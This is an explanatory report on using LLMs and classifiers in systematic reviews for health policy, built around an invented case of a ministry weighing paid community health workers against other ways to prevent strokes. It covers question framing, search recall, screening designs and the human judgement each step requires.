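# Human judgement in AI-assisted evidence synthesis for health policy

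## How health policy uses systematic reviews, and where AI enters

In a systematic review, a team states a question, looks for all the relevant research, judges how far to trust each study, and combines the results by methods it fixed in advance. Systematic reviews are the main form of evidence synthesis. Governments rely on them because the older alternative, an expert's summary of whatever studies are at hand, leaves too much room for picking convenient ones. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews and publishes a widely used handbook on how to do them, reports that two thirds of the World Health Organization's new guidelines from the past five years cite at least one of its reviews. Findings often reach a minister through a policy brief, a short document that sets out a problem, the options and the evidence on each option.

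Reviewers have used software to sort their reading for years. Since about 2023 they have also used large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that can process and produce language in response to instructions. The easiest way to see where these tools fit is to follow a single review from start to finish.

### From a ministry's question to a decision

This case and its numbers are invented. A health ministry asks whether to pay community health workers (local people with some basic training) to manage high blood pressure.

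The question is too vague to search for as it stands, so officials and reviewers together break it into parts, usually the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (Tu, Farina and colleagues, 2026) adds the study design. The question might then become, "In randomised trials, do adults with high blood pressure who get visits from paid community health workers have lower blood pressure and fewer strokes than adults who get usual clinic care?" *Starting a review*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), recommends involving patients and policy makers at this stage, since their priorities may differ from those of researchers.

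The review team then turns the question into a protocol, a plan that sets out the methods and the eligibility criteria, which are the rules for which studies to include. Reviewers who already know the studies can end up choosing criteria that favour the ones they like, so the team writes the protocol, as far as possible, without looking at results. Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone, and it expects the team to include expertise in the topic, review methods and statistics.

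Next, a librarian or information specialist takes the protocol and builds search strings for databases such as MEDLINE, the large index of medical journals. *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of 185 librarians, put the average time for a librarian's standard tasks on a review at 26.9 hours; the survey found that writing the search and translating it from one database to another took up the largest part. What comes out is a list of records, mostly titles with abstracts. The ministry's search returns 10,000 of them, of which 40 are relevant. (Real studies often produce several records each. Here every record is one study, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

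Two reviewers independently screen the records against the eligibility criteria, first on title and abstract and then, for those that remain, on the full text. The studies that pass both stages are included in the review. The reviewers settle disagreements by consensus or bring in a third reviewer, under the rules in *Selection of studies*, part of the manual of JBI, another large evidence-synthesis organisation. At an assumed half a minute per record, the first pass alone takes each reviewer 83 hours.

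The reviewers copy the study characteristics and results from the included reports into a structured form. This is called data extraction, and Cochrane again wants two people to do it separately. Reviewers who understand trial methods also read each report to judge the study's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting pushed its result away from the truth. They give reasons for each judgement.

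A statistician takes the extracted numbers and pools them, generally as a weighted mean. If trial *i* found a difference in blood pressure of *y*ᵢ between its two groups, with standard error SEᵢ, the simplest version is

pooled effect = Σ(*w*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

so that precise trials, which tend to be the big ones, count for more. The product is one estimate with a margin of uncertainty. The review team then rates its certainty in that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low, using a system named GRADE.

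Policy analysts, in the ministry or in a research unit that serves it, usually take over at this point. They combine the estimates and ratings with what they know about budgets and staffing, and write the brief. A guideline panel or a committee of officials weighs the options and makes a recommendation, and the minister decides whether to accept it. A panel needs more than the pooled effect. *Development of living evidence-informed guidelines, part 4* (2026) describes the job of reviews as synthesising evidence on each aspect that a recommendation must take into account. For the ministry, this could mean separate evidence on cost, or on whether patients welcome home visits from a health worker.

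### Why there is pressure to use AI

Systematic reviews are slow to produce. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* gives 10 to 14 months for a typical medical review without naming a source, but published measurements are similar or longer. A 2017 analysis of 195 reviews found that writing and publishing one took an average of 67 weeks, about 15 months, according to *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*. For reviews of animal studies, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* measured a median of 11.5 months from start to journal submission and 16.2 months to publication. The review teams had expected to need 6.8 months.

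The figures cover different periods, so they aren't exactly comparable. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* gives a median as short as 8 months for 2013, counted from the search to publication, and one as long as 2.4 years for Cochrane reviews, counted from the protocol. Even at the shortest median, a ministry that asks a question in January would probably wait until at least autumn for an answer.

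Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of clinical trials, have been rising. Each new trial adds to the screening for the next review and may make the last one out of date. Cochrane's *Selecting studies* (2022) lists updating as the last of a review's ten steps. The New Republic reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date by the time they appeared. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told the magazine that the present way of working is "not sustainable going forward".

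### The kinds of tool

James Thomas and Kaitlyn Hair work on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers for people who make, test and use AI tools. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, they list tools ranging from simple rule-based programs to agents. Most of what follows is about classifiers, LLMs and agents.

Reviewers train a classifier by marking some records as relevant or irrelevant. The software finds patterns of words that separate the two groups, scores every remaining record, and lists those most likely to be relevant first. The New Republic points out that such software sets only the order of reading and leaves the decision with the reviewer. This is true as long as the reviewer reads every record. If the reviewer stops after 4,000 of 10,000 records, the other 6,000 are excluded because of their scores.

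An LLM can work without labelled examples. The reviewer gives it a text and a question, such as whether an abstract describes a randomised trial of community health workers or how many people in each group had a stroke, and the model writes an answer. The same model can also suggest a risk-of-bias rating or draft a paragraph of the brief. This flexibility makes its output less predictable than a classifier's. The answer can change when the reviewer rewords the question slightly or asks the same question on another day. LLMs also sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements with no basis in the text.

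An agent is software, now usually built around an LLM, that carries out several steps in sequence, using the output of one as the input to the next. It might write the search, run it, screen the results, extract the data and draft a summary without anyone intervening between steps. From the user's perspective, some commercial products already do much of this. Elicit and SciSpace take a typed question and return a summary of the research with its sources, so a single request covers search, selection and synthesis.

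Together, the tools now cover nearly every step of the ministry's review. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (Jay, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) lists searching, screening, data extraction, risk-of-bias assessment and reporting; Thomas and Hair also mention formulating the question and translating search queries. The quality of the finished reviews is much less clear. Jay and colleagues observe that most evaluations have tested one task at a time, and that review authors disclose their use of AI so unevenly that a reader often can't tell which steps involved it. Their own comparison of published reviews with and without reported AI use is due for final analysis by April 2027.

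### Measuring how well a screener does

Tests of these tools lean on a few measures, and the ministry's 10,000 records are enough to define them. Suppose a screener, human or machine, sorts the records like this:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 38 | 498 | 536 |
| Rejected | 2 | 9,462 | 9,464 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant studies that the screener keeps (38 of 40, or 95%). Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that it rejects (9,462 of 9,960, also 95%). Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant (38 of 536, or about 7%).

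A screener with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a precision of only 7% when irrelevant records outnumber relevant ones by 249 to 1, because even a 5% error rate among the irrelevant records produces far more wrong inclusions than correct ones. The same imbalance makes the percentage of correct decisions nearly worthless as a measure of screening, since a screener that rejects every record is right 99.6% of the time but finds no relevant ones.

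The measures also apply to searches. Arber, Wood and Miller (2024), in *Search strategy development*, write that review searches aim to be as extensive as possible, and Cochrane accepts that precision will probably be low as a result. The ministry's search has a precision of 0.4%. Its sensitivity is unknown, because nobody has a list of the relevant studies it missed.

Reviewers treat wrongly rejecting a record as a more serious mistake than wrongly keeping one. Someone can rule out a wrongly kept record in a few minutes with the full text, but a wrongly rejected record is usually lost because nobody has a reason to look at it again. The stopping rules of CESAR, a Cochrane project that will try out AI tools in roughly 15 review updates, reflect this difference. Flemyng reports in *Right tool, right job* that the project will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%,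 though it hopes to see 95%. The minimum for specificity, which the project checks only at the full-text stage, is 50%.

At 80% sensitivity, the ministry would lose 8 of the 40 trials. How much this matters depends on which eight are lost, and sensitivity doesn't measure this because a trial of 60 people and a trial of 6,000 each count as one study. Losses also compound across stages. An agent that retains 95% of the relevant studies at each of three stages ends up with about 34 of the 40. Thomas and Hair ask for a separate evaluation of each tool in a multi-stage system.

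### Error and authority

There are two easily confused reasons to keep a person involved in a step of a review. The tool may make errors, or the step may require someone with the authority to choose between values or accept responsibility for the result.

According to Tu and colleagues, a common error in data extraction is entering a standard error in the column for standard deviations. Trial reports give both. The standard deviation describes how much individual patients vary, and the standard error describes how uncertain their average is. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so in a trial with 100 patients in each group it is a tenth of the size. Entering it as the standard deviation makes the trial look ten times as precise as it was and, under the simple weighting above, increases its weight a hundredfold. This one mistake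 in the ministry's spreadsheet could determine the pooled result. An LLM can make it, and so can a tired reviewer, which is why a second person checks. If a tool came to make it less often than people do, the case for that check would weaken.

Choosing what to fund requires authority as well as evidence. Suppose a flawless review finds, with high certainty, that paid workers lower blood pressure by a worthwhile amount, but the same money would also staff several maternity clinics. No trial can show which of these the ministry ought to buy, so reading trials more accurately does not settle the choice. Someone with the authority to choose has to do so, and then answer for it to the people who went without. People are also responsible for the review itself. Under Cochrane's policy, Flemyng writes, review authors answer for their research, including the decision to use AI in it.

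One way to tell the two reasons apart is to ask whether a person would still have anything to do if the tool never erred. The answer often depends on a detail, such as how the protocol defines pay. For example, one of the 10,000 records might describe a trial in which the health workers received bicycles and phone credit but no wage. A tool that keeps this trial has made an error if the protocol states that only money counts as pay. But if the protocol doesn't say what counts, there is no correct answer yet for the tool to match, and someone has to decide what the ministry meant by paying.

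## Choosing the question and the search

The ministry has to settle more than what counts as pay before anyone can write a search. A policy question needs a population, intervention, comparator and outcomes (PICO), as well as a setting, a time horizon and a list of acceptable study designs. Together these choices, including those that look technical, determine which options the minister will see and what will count as success.

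### One policy problem, two questions

Suppose two officials each draft the ministry's question. One asks whether community health workers lower blood pressure at 12 months compared with usual care. The other asks which affordable option would prevent the most strokes in rural districts.

| | Blood pressure question | Stroke question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with high blood pressure | All adults |
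| Intervention | Visits from paid community health workers | Health workers, pharmacists, combination pills or salt policy |
| Comparator | Usual clinic care | The other options, for the same money |
| Outcome | Blood pressure | Strokes |
| Setting | Anywhere | Rural districts |
| Time horizon | 12 months | Five years or more |
| Study designs | Randomised trials | Randomised trials, plus studies of places before and after a new law |

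(A combination pill puts two or more blood pressure drugs in one tablet. Salt policy might mean a legal limit on salt in bread.)

The blood pressure question leads the review team to the 40 trials among the 10,000 records. If those trials show a clear drop in blood pressure, the team reports that health workers are effective, and the ministry hires them.

The stroke question removes some of those 40 trials and brings in many other studies. The team excludes trials from city clinics unless it decides that their results carry over to villages. Deciding whether to include trials that measured only blood pressure is harder, because strokes are so rare that most trials record too few to be useful. If 1% of patients have a stroke each year and health workers prevent a fifth of those strokes, a one-year trial needs about 35,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.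 The team therefore has to find very large or very long trials, or estimate strokes from blood pressure and defend the assumptions. A government can't easily randomise a national limit on salt, so admitting only randomised trials could rule out that policy before anyone looks at the evidence.

Now give the ministry 1 million a year to spend, in whatever currency it uses, and invent some results:

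strokes prevented per year = people reached × annual stroke risk × share of strokes prevented

| Option | Cost per person | People reached | Stroke risk | Share prevented | Strokes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 20 | 50,000 | 1% | 20% | 100 |
| Pharmacists | 25 | 40,000 | 1% | 20% | 80 |
| Combination pills | 10 | 100,000 | 1% | 15% | 150 |
| Salt limit | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 5% | 200 |

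The salt limit does the least for each person but prevents the most strokes, because it reaches everybody. A ministry that asked the stroke question would probably choose it, while one that asked the blood pressure question would hire health workers and never learn that the salt limit would have prevented more strokes. This could happen even if both review teams made no mistakes in searching, screening, extraction or pooling.

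This doesn't make the broader question better. If the salt limit prevented 3% of strokes instead of 5%, it would prevent 120 a year, and combination pills would be the better option. The 5% estimate probably rests on weaker studies than any in the blood pressure review. The narrow question has a firmer answer, but the ministry may not have needed it.

### Who gets to choose

Several rows of the first table are choices of value or policy. Comparing health workers with usual care tests whether they improve on what the ministry does now, while comparing them with other options at equal cost tests whether they are the best use of the money. A 12-month horizon suits an annual budget but disadvantages options whose benefits take longer to appear. "Most strokes" gives a stroke at age 50 the same weight as one at 85. The restriction to rural districts is a judgement about who has the stronger claim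 on public money, which the later section on equity discusses. Someone in the finance ministry also has to define "affordable".

Other choices are more technical. A methodologist knows better than a minister how far to trust a before-and-after study. But even after the methodologist explains that such studies give weaker evidence, someone has to decide whether weak evidence on a promising option is more useful than none.

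Cochrane advises involving patients and policy makers at this stage, and that advice matters most for these choices. Officials know what the ministry could buy and when the decision is due. Patients may care about things that neither official wrote down, such as side effects or a half-day journey to refill a prescription. Health workers know whether they have time for more visits. A salt limit would also affect shopkeepers and bakers, though the team should record the bakers' financial interest.

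The review team might interview the officials first, then ask a small group of patients and health workers to list and rank the outcomes they care about. The team then circulates a draft question, notes where people disagree, and asks the ministry to decide and give its reasons. All this has to happen before the team completes the protocol. If patients first see the question after screening has begun, adding an outcome may mean rechecking thousands of records, and adding an option means a new search.

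### Writing the search

The information specialist turns the agreed question into a Boolean query, a string of search terms in which OR links words for the same idea and AND links the ideas. A bare version for the blood pressure question would be:

(community health worker OR lay health worker OR village health worker) AND (hypertension OR blood pressure)

A search misses studies if it leaves out the only synonym they use, or if it uses AND to require an idea that their titles, abstracts and subject headings don't mention. For example, adding "AND stroke" would exclude a trial that counted strokes but reported only blood pressure in its abstract. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for systematic reviews. To guard against this problem, the system's instructions make an outcome in the research question a required search term only if the user asks for the search itself to use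 it.

LLMs can help draft much of a review's question and search strategy. *A structured framework for effective and responsible generative artificial intelligence* says chatbots can suggest preliminary research questions, synonyms, Boolean operators, suitable databases and subject headings, but warns that they don't replace an information specialist. Thomas and Hair say a person must check the output when AI is used to formulate questions or translate search queries.

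AI search tools often miss most of the relevant studies, which explains the caution. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, a presentation in the National Academies' webinar series *Finding What Works in Health Care*, Adam (2026) summarised 18 studies that compared 22 AI search tools with searches developed by people. Median recall was 17% (range 0% to 97%). A tool with median recall would find about 7 of the ministry's 40 trials. In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) found three studies of searching, in which the tools missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies. In one of the three, the tools took 5 to 57 minutes to design searches that took people 644 minutes.

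A range of 0% to 97% suggests that the model and the set-up matter a great deal. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, tried ten LLMs with several prompts on about 70 published reviews. The human-written searches had an average recall of 84%. The best LLM result was 65%, from OpenAI's o1. Zephyr, a small open model, reached 17% with the same prompt. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better. In a case study on rabies vaccines, GPT-4 and two other models wrote queries that required each record to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". This excludes most of the trials reviewers are looking for, an error a librarian would spot by reading the query.

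Wang and colleagues also gave the models known relevant studies for a second set of 40 search topics. When they used OR to combine the queries from all the known studies, GPT-3.5 reached 74% recall, about the same as the human searches at 72%. But precision fell to about 0.02%, compared with 3.4% for the human searches. At that precision, a search that found the ministry's 40 trials would return 200,000 records, and the first pass would take each reviewer about 1,700 hours instead of 83.

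More recent work reports much better results. Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, split the task of writing a search into four prompts, which extract the PICO elements, name the concepts, list keywords and build the query. They tested the chain on 81 reviews with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. With the PICO elements supplied in the dataset, average recall was 62%, and 18 of the 81 searches found none of the target studies. When the model first restated each review's objective and then extracted the PICO elements with a new prompt, average recall rose to 87%, and only 3 searches found none of the target studies.

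That is a large gain from stating the question better, though the new prompt may account for some of it. The test was also lenient. The model built its objectives from the titles and abstracts of finished reviews, whereas a ministry starts with a vague request. The dataset left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 citations, so it would have excluded the ministry's search, which returned 10,000. Finally, the researchers focused on recall and left the screening burden to later steps.

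Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, instead trained a model specifically to write these queries, using reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. They report that AutoBool approaches the effectiveness of expert searches while retrieving 10 to 16 times fewer documents. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, give the reported recall of TrialMind, a system for clinical evidence, as 71% to 83%, against 14% to 23% for human-written baselines. Those baselines are far below the 84% that Wang and colleagues measured for published searches. They probably weren't the kind of search that a librarian spends weeks refining, so TrialMind's lead may be weak evidence of how it compares with one.

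### Getting the same search twice

A published Boolean query is easy to check because anyone can rerun it in the same database with the same cut-off date and get much the same records. An LLM may write a different query each time. Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, note that fixing the random seed, a setting meant to make outputs repeatable, doesn't guarantee identical output from the commercial models they used.

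Staudinger and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier result in which the best ChatGPT prompt had reached about 50% recall. Using a later version of GPT-3.5, they got between 7% and 15%. Wang and colleagues then ran that same version with nearly the same prompts and got between 34% and 51%. Most of the gap arose because Wang and colleagues checked whether each query was valid and asked for another if it wasn't, while Staudinger and colleagues let malformed queries run and return nothing.

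A review team that uses an LLM to help write a search query should save and publish the final query. Readers can then judge the query itself, so how it was produced matters less. This isn't possible with tools that take a typed question and return papers without showing what they searched. Adam's standard is that searches should be reproducible and that a person should be able to evaluate them.

The team can also test a query against trials it already knows. Finding nine of ten known trials is encouraging but not conclusive, because a query with a true recall of 70% would find at least nine about 15% of the time. Known trials also tend to be famous and so easier to find. Better tools could reduce the work of checking queries.

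### How the wording of criteria affects screening

A protocol's eligibility criteria used to be instructions only for people, who could ask each other what a phrase meant, but they now also serve as prompts for LLMs. In *Transforming literature screening*, Delgado-Chaves, Jennings and colleagues (2025) used 18 LLMs to screen the records from three finished reviews, which covered physiotherapy, inherited nerve disease and the cost-effectiveness of AI in health care. They turned each criterion into a true-or-false prompt, and a record passed only if every answer was true.

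They report that an LLM could cut the second reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%. The first reviewer still reads every record, and the second reads only those where the first reviewer and the LLM disagree or where the LLM gave no usable answer. The cuts were 89% to 93% in the physiotherapy review, 83% to 90% in the nerve disease review, and 33% to 56% in the AI review, which had only 66 records.

The two high ranges are less impressive than they look because people rejected most records at this stage, which also makes the percentage of correct decisions a poor measure of screening. In the physiotherapy review, people passed 181 of 4,501 records. A program that rejected every record would have agreed with them 96% of the time, and so would have cut the second reviewer's reading by more than any of the 18 models did. The same is true of the nerve disease review.

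Delgado-Chaves and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how the criteria and the model interact, and they advise teams to refine the criteria with an LLM's help before screening. Cruz and colleagues cite the study as showing that results depended strongly on wording. In the experiment behind the conclusion, however, the researchers kept the LLMs' true and false answers and changed how they were combined, training a second program to weigh them instead of requiring all to be true. The second program found more of the relevant records. The share of correct decisions rose from 40% to 65% in the AI review, barely changed in the nerve disease review, and fell from 92% to 74% in the physiotherapy review.

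The all-true rule is strict because it keeps a record only if the model judges that every criterion is met. The physiotherapy review had seven criteria. If a model judges each one correctly for 95% of relevant records, and its errors are independent, it will judge all seven correctly for only about 70% of those records. A team can therefore lose relevant studies just by splitting its criteria into more parts.

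Other evidence also suggests, less directly, that the wording of a criterion affects screening. In *Validation of automated paper screening for esophagectomy systematic review*, GPT-4 screened 1,967 records about complications of surgery to remove the oesophagus. It agreed with human reviewers on 86% of decisions when the criterion covered risk factors around the time of the operation, and on 79% when the criterion covered only risk factors before it. But these criteria differ in meaning as well as wording. A cleaner test would keep the meaning fixed and change only the phrasing. The EPPI-Centre, a research unit at University College London, recommends this kind of check for LLM tools, to see whether small changes in the input substantially change the output.

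Reviewers already routinely reword prompts until the tool performs well. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* describes refining prompts repeatedly, with recall as the first priority. But rewording a prompt can also change the ministry's question, and accuracy figures won't show this. Suppose a reviewer finds that the LLM keeps more trials when "paid" becomes "paid or otherwise compensated". The trial with bicycles and phone credit is now eligible, and the reviewer has decided what the ministry meant by paying. Reviewers can make edits that only clarify the prompt, but any edit that changes which studies are eligible should go back to whoever approved the question.

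### Could an LLM ask a better question?

People also frame questions narrowly. The ministry began by asking about community health workers, perhaps because someone had proposed them, and a review team with a deadline has good reason to answer the question it was given. An LLM asked for other ways to prevent strokes in rural districts could list pharmacists, combination pills and salt limits in seconds, and could suggest outcomes that the officials forgot. This is a good reason to use one early, when someone can easily cross out a poor suggestion.

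We do not know how often it would help. Clark and colleagues left planning tasks out of their review, and all the search studies above begin with a question already settled. They measure how well a model turns a question into a query, not whether it notices that the question is too narrow. A useful experiment would have officials frame the same policy problem with and without an LLM, then compare the options they considered and kept.

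The tools can also push towards narrow questions. Under ReviewPilot's instructions, the model must keep to the research scope the user states, so a narrow request stays narrow. This is sensible for a search tool, because quietly broadening the question would be worse. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Library notes that reviews of drug trials may suit AI better than other topics because trial reports are more standardised. A ministry that wants a fast, mostly automated review therefore has a reason to prefer the blood pressure question, regardless of what its rural districts need.

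PARIS goes further and has an agent scope the question from a one-sentence goal. The system must stop for a human decision on borderline papers, on whether the collected studies are adequate, and on the outline of the synthesis. The first of these stops comes after the agent has scoped the question and the system has run the search. The second was useful in a trial run on chatbots in university teaching, where the changes that followed it raised the number of pre-2023 studies from 1 to 19. A person reviewing the collection can notice that older studies are missing, but will find it harder to notice that nobody searched for salt policy, because nothing in the collection would show the gap.

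Widening the question also takes more time. If the stroke question returned 35,000 records, the first pass would take each reviewer about 290 hours. The ministry may have to drop an option to get an answer before the budget closes, and an LLM can estimate how many hours each option would add. But dropping the pharmacist option to save a month also limits what the public gets to consider, and the officials who decide to drop it should be ready to explain their decision to pharmacists.

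## Screening studies for inclusion

The ministry's search has returned 10,000 records, and someone now has to pick out the 40 relevant ones. Usually, two people read every record. This imperfect method is the standard an AI tool has to meet.

### How many studies people miss

In 2020, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues reported a randomised trial of abstract screening in *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*. They recruited volunteers through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where people help sort research records, and randomly assigned 280 of them to 100 abstracts each, on either a drug topic or a public health topic. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, so about 12 people judged each one. The researchers compared these decisions with two published reviews.

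Gartlehner and colleagues found that one person screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies (sensitivity 86.6%, 95% CI 80.6% to 91.2%), while pairs missed 2.5% (sensitivity 97.5%). In the ministry's review, one person would lose about 5 of the 40 trials and two people about 1. Pairs also kept more irrelevant records (specificity 68.7%, against 79.2% for one person), as expected if a record passes whenever either person keeps it. If the two people's mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same study 1.8% of the time. The actual figure of 2.5% is slightly higher, presumably because some abstracts mislead almost everyone.

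Experience makes a large difference to how many studies a reviewer misses when screening alone. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, gathered four evaluations of single screening. The median share of missed studies was 3% for six experienced reviewers and 13% for three less experienced ones, and the worst single result was 58%. One of the four evaluations, *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (2002), found that single reviewers missed 8% on average and pairs missed almost none.

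However, using one reviewer instead of two cuts screening time by about 60%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. Most of the AI designs below are meant to save that time without losing the extra studies a second reviewer finds.

### Ranking with a stopping rule

*TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a free browser extension that offers both a classifier and LLM screening. The classifier ranks the unread records and updates the order after each of the reviewer's decisions. If this works, the reviewer sees nearly all the relevant records early.

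Knowing when to stop screening is the hard part. One rule in the extension is to stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. Suppose the ministry's reviewer has read 4,000 records and ten relevant ones remain, scattered at random among the other 6,000. There is a 71% chance that the next 200 records would all be irrelevant, so a run of 200 is weak evidence that nothing is left. A good ranking makes the run more informative because the order isn't random. But the trials still missing are the ones the classifier scored low, perhaps because their records use the term "village volunteers" for the health workers.

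The extension's other rule, which Callaghan and Müller-Hansen developed, is a statistical test of whether the reviewer has reached a target sensitivity. In a simplified version, the reviewer stops following the ranking and reads a random sample of what is left. Say the reviewer has found 38 relevant records. Sensitivity is then at least 95% only if no more than 2 remain, so the reviewer works out how likely it would be to find none in the sample if 3 remained. For a sample that makes up a fraction *f* of the unread records,

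probability of finding none ≈ (1 − *f*)³

This drops below 5% once *f* passes 63%. To be 95% confident of having reached 95% sensitivity, the reviewer would have to read about 3,800 of the remaining 6,000 records and find nothing relevant. For a target of 80% sensitivity, about 1,550 would be enough.

Published estimates of the work saved often leave out the work of deciding when to stop screening. A common measure, work saved over sampling, is the share of records a reviewer could skip and still find 95% of the relevant ones, beyond what they could skip by reading in random order. Kataoka and colleagues used an LLM's scores to rank the records from five sepsis reviews and got savings of 46% to 89%. But the calculation finds the stopping point by using which records are already known to be relevant, and a reviewer screening for a new review doesn't have that information.

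### Giving the decision to an LLM

In the extension's LLM mode, the team pastes in its eligibility criteria and the LLM turns them into a screening prompt, which the team can edit. For each title and abstract, the LLM then returns a probability that the record belongs in the review, along with reasons and the passages it relied on. The team sets a threshold and keeps every record above it.

Suppose an LLM does this for the ministry with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It keeps 38 of the 40 relevant studies. It also passes on 20% of the 9,960 irrelevant records, which is 1,992. It therefore loses fewer studies than one person and slightly more than two. What happens to the review depends on where the team puts it:

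| Design | Relevant studies lost | Hours people spend on titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | 83 |
| Two people | 1 | 167 |
| One person and the LLM, with a second person settling disagreements | 1 | 110 |
| LLM alone | 2 | 0 |
| LLM first, then one person reads what it kept | 7 | 17 |
| LLM first, then two people read what it kept | 3 | 34 |

The human error rates come from the 2020 trial, the reading speed is the half minute per record assumed earlier, and the calculation treats everyone's errors as independent. (Half a minute is optimistic. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites 0.9 minutes per abstract and 7 minutes per full text.)

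With the LLM as second screener, a relevant study is excluded without further review only if both the first person and the LLM reject it. The second person reads about 3,240 records instead of 10,000. Delgado-Chaves and colleagues assumed this arrangement when they estimated workload savings, and on these numbers it is about as safe as having two people screen every record.

Having an LLM screen first and one person read only what it kept is much riskier, because each stage can only remove studies. This design misses more eligible studies than one person screening alone, but it is tempting because it takes 17 hours instead of 83.

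Using the LLM as sole screener saves 83 hours by removing all reading at this stage, but it sends 2,030 records to full text. At 7 minutes each, those would take a reviewer 237 hours. Teams therefore need either a much more specific tool or someone to reread the abstracts, and rereading brings back the losses in the last two rows.

These calculations assume that the person and the LLM make errors independently, which is a weak assumption. An abstract that never mentions blood pressure may mislead both. The person may also see the LLM's answer first, which invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it conflicts with the evidence or one's own judgement. In Kataoka and colleagues' extension, a person who reviews abstracts after the LLM has run sees the LLM's probability for each record. The default at the full-text stage is more careful, highlighting the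 passages the LLM picked out but hiding its decision and whether each passage counts for or against inclusion. A team that wants an independent second opinion should hide the LLM's answer at both stages until the person has decided.

### Running the LLM several times

Another design runs the same LLM several times, or runs several LLMs, and accepts the answer when all the runs agree. A person reads the records where the runs disagree.

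How much repeated screening helps depends on whether the LLM's errors vary between runs. If an LLM has an independent 5% chance of rejecting any given relevant record on each run, three runs would all reject the same record about once in 8,000 times, so a person would see nearly every mistake. An LLM that always rejects the same 2 of the ministry's 40 trials would also have 95% sensitivity, but repeating the screening would never recover those two.

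LLM screeners can give inconsistent results, and they can also be consistently inaccurate. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran 12 LLMs released between 2023 and 2025 five times each on two software engineering reviews. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, but the accuracy of some models still changed from run to run. On the first review, GPT-4o averaged 83% with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku scored 61% on all five runs, tying for last place.

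Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model on 315 labelled abstracts from a review about computer science education and then applied it to 8,277 others. It made identical decisions at three temperatures, missing 3 of 34 relevant studies each time. Temperature should make no difference here, because the team also reports using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word.

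Using different models gives somewhat more independence. Kataoka and colleagues kept any record that either Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.6 kept, which raised sensitivity from 93.6% with Gemini alone to 95.4%. But Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, point out that LLMs share much of their training data and probably make correlated mistakes. High agreement among them may mean either that they are reliable or that they are all wrong about the same papers.

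### When a missed study matters

Losing 2 trials out of 40 could change nothing, or it could change the ministry's decision. Under the simple weighting from the first section, leaving out a trial moves the pooled result by

change = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (pooled result − trial's result)

where *p* is the trial's share of the total weight and the pooled result is the one that includes it. Say the 40 trials together show that health workers lower blood pressure by 5 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the usual unit. If a screener misses a small trial with 0.5% of the weight that found no effect, the estimate rises by 0.025 mmHg, which nobody would notice. If the missed trial also found no effect but has 20% of the weight, the estimate rises to 6.25 mmHg and the programme looks a quarter more effective than it is. And if a trial with 20% of the weight found exactly 5 mmHg, missing it leaves the estimate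 alone and widens its margin of uncertainty by about 12%.

A small trial can also matter for reasons the formula does not include. It might be the only trial to report a harm, or the only one from a rural district.

There is a little evidence on how often missed studies change a review's findings. Waffenschmidt and colleagues found reports on seven single screenings in which someone had checked how the missed studies affected the findings. The findings changed substantially in three, all done by the same less experienced reviewer. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* notes that one of the earlier studies combined single screening with ranking tools and found no change in conclusions. Seven screenings are too few to give a rate, but they show that missed studies sometimes change the findings substantially.

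### Why LLM results differ so much

Kataoka and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis in which Kim and colleagues pooled 15 LLM-based screening models and estimated sensitivity at 81% (95% confidence interval 62% to 92%). At 81%, the ministry would lose about 8 trials, more than if one person did the screening. Kataoka and colleagues also cite two individual studies for sensitivities of 96% to 100%, but Huotala and colleagues report 76% for one of them.

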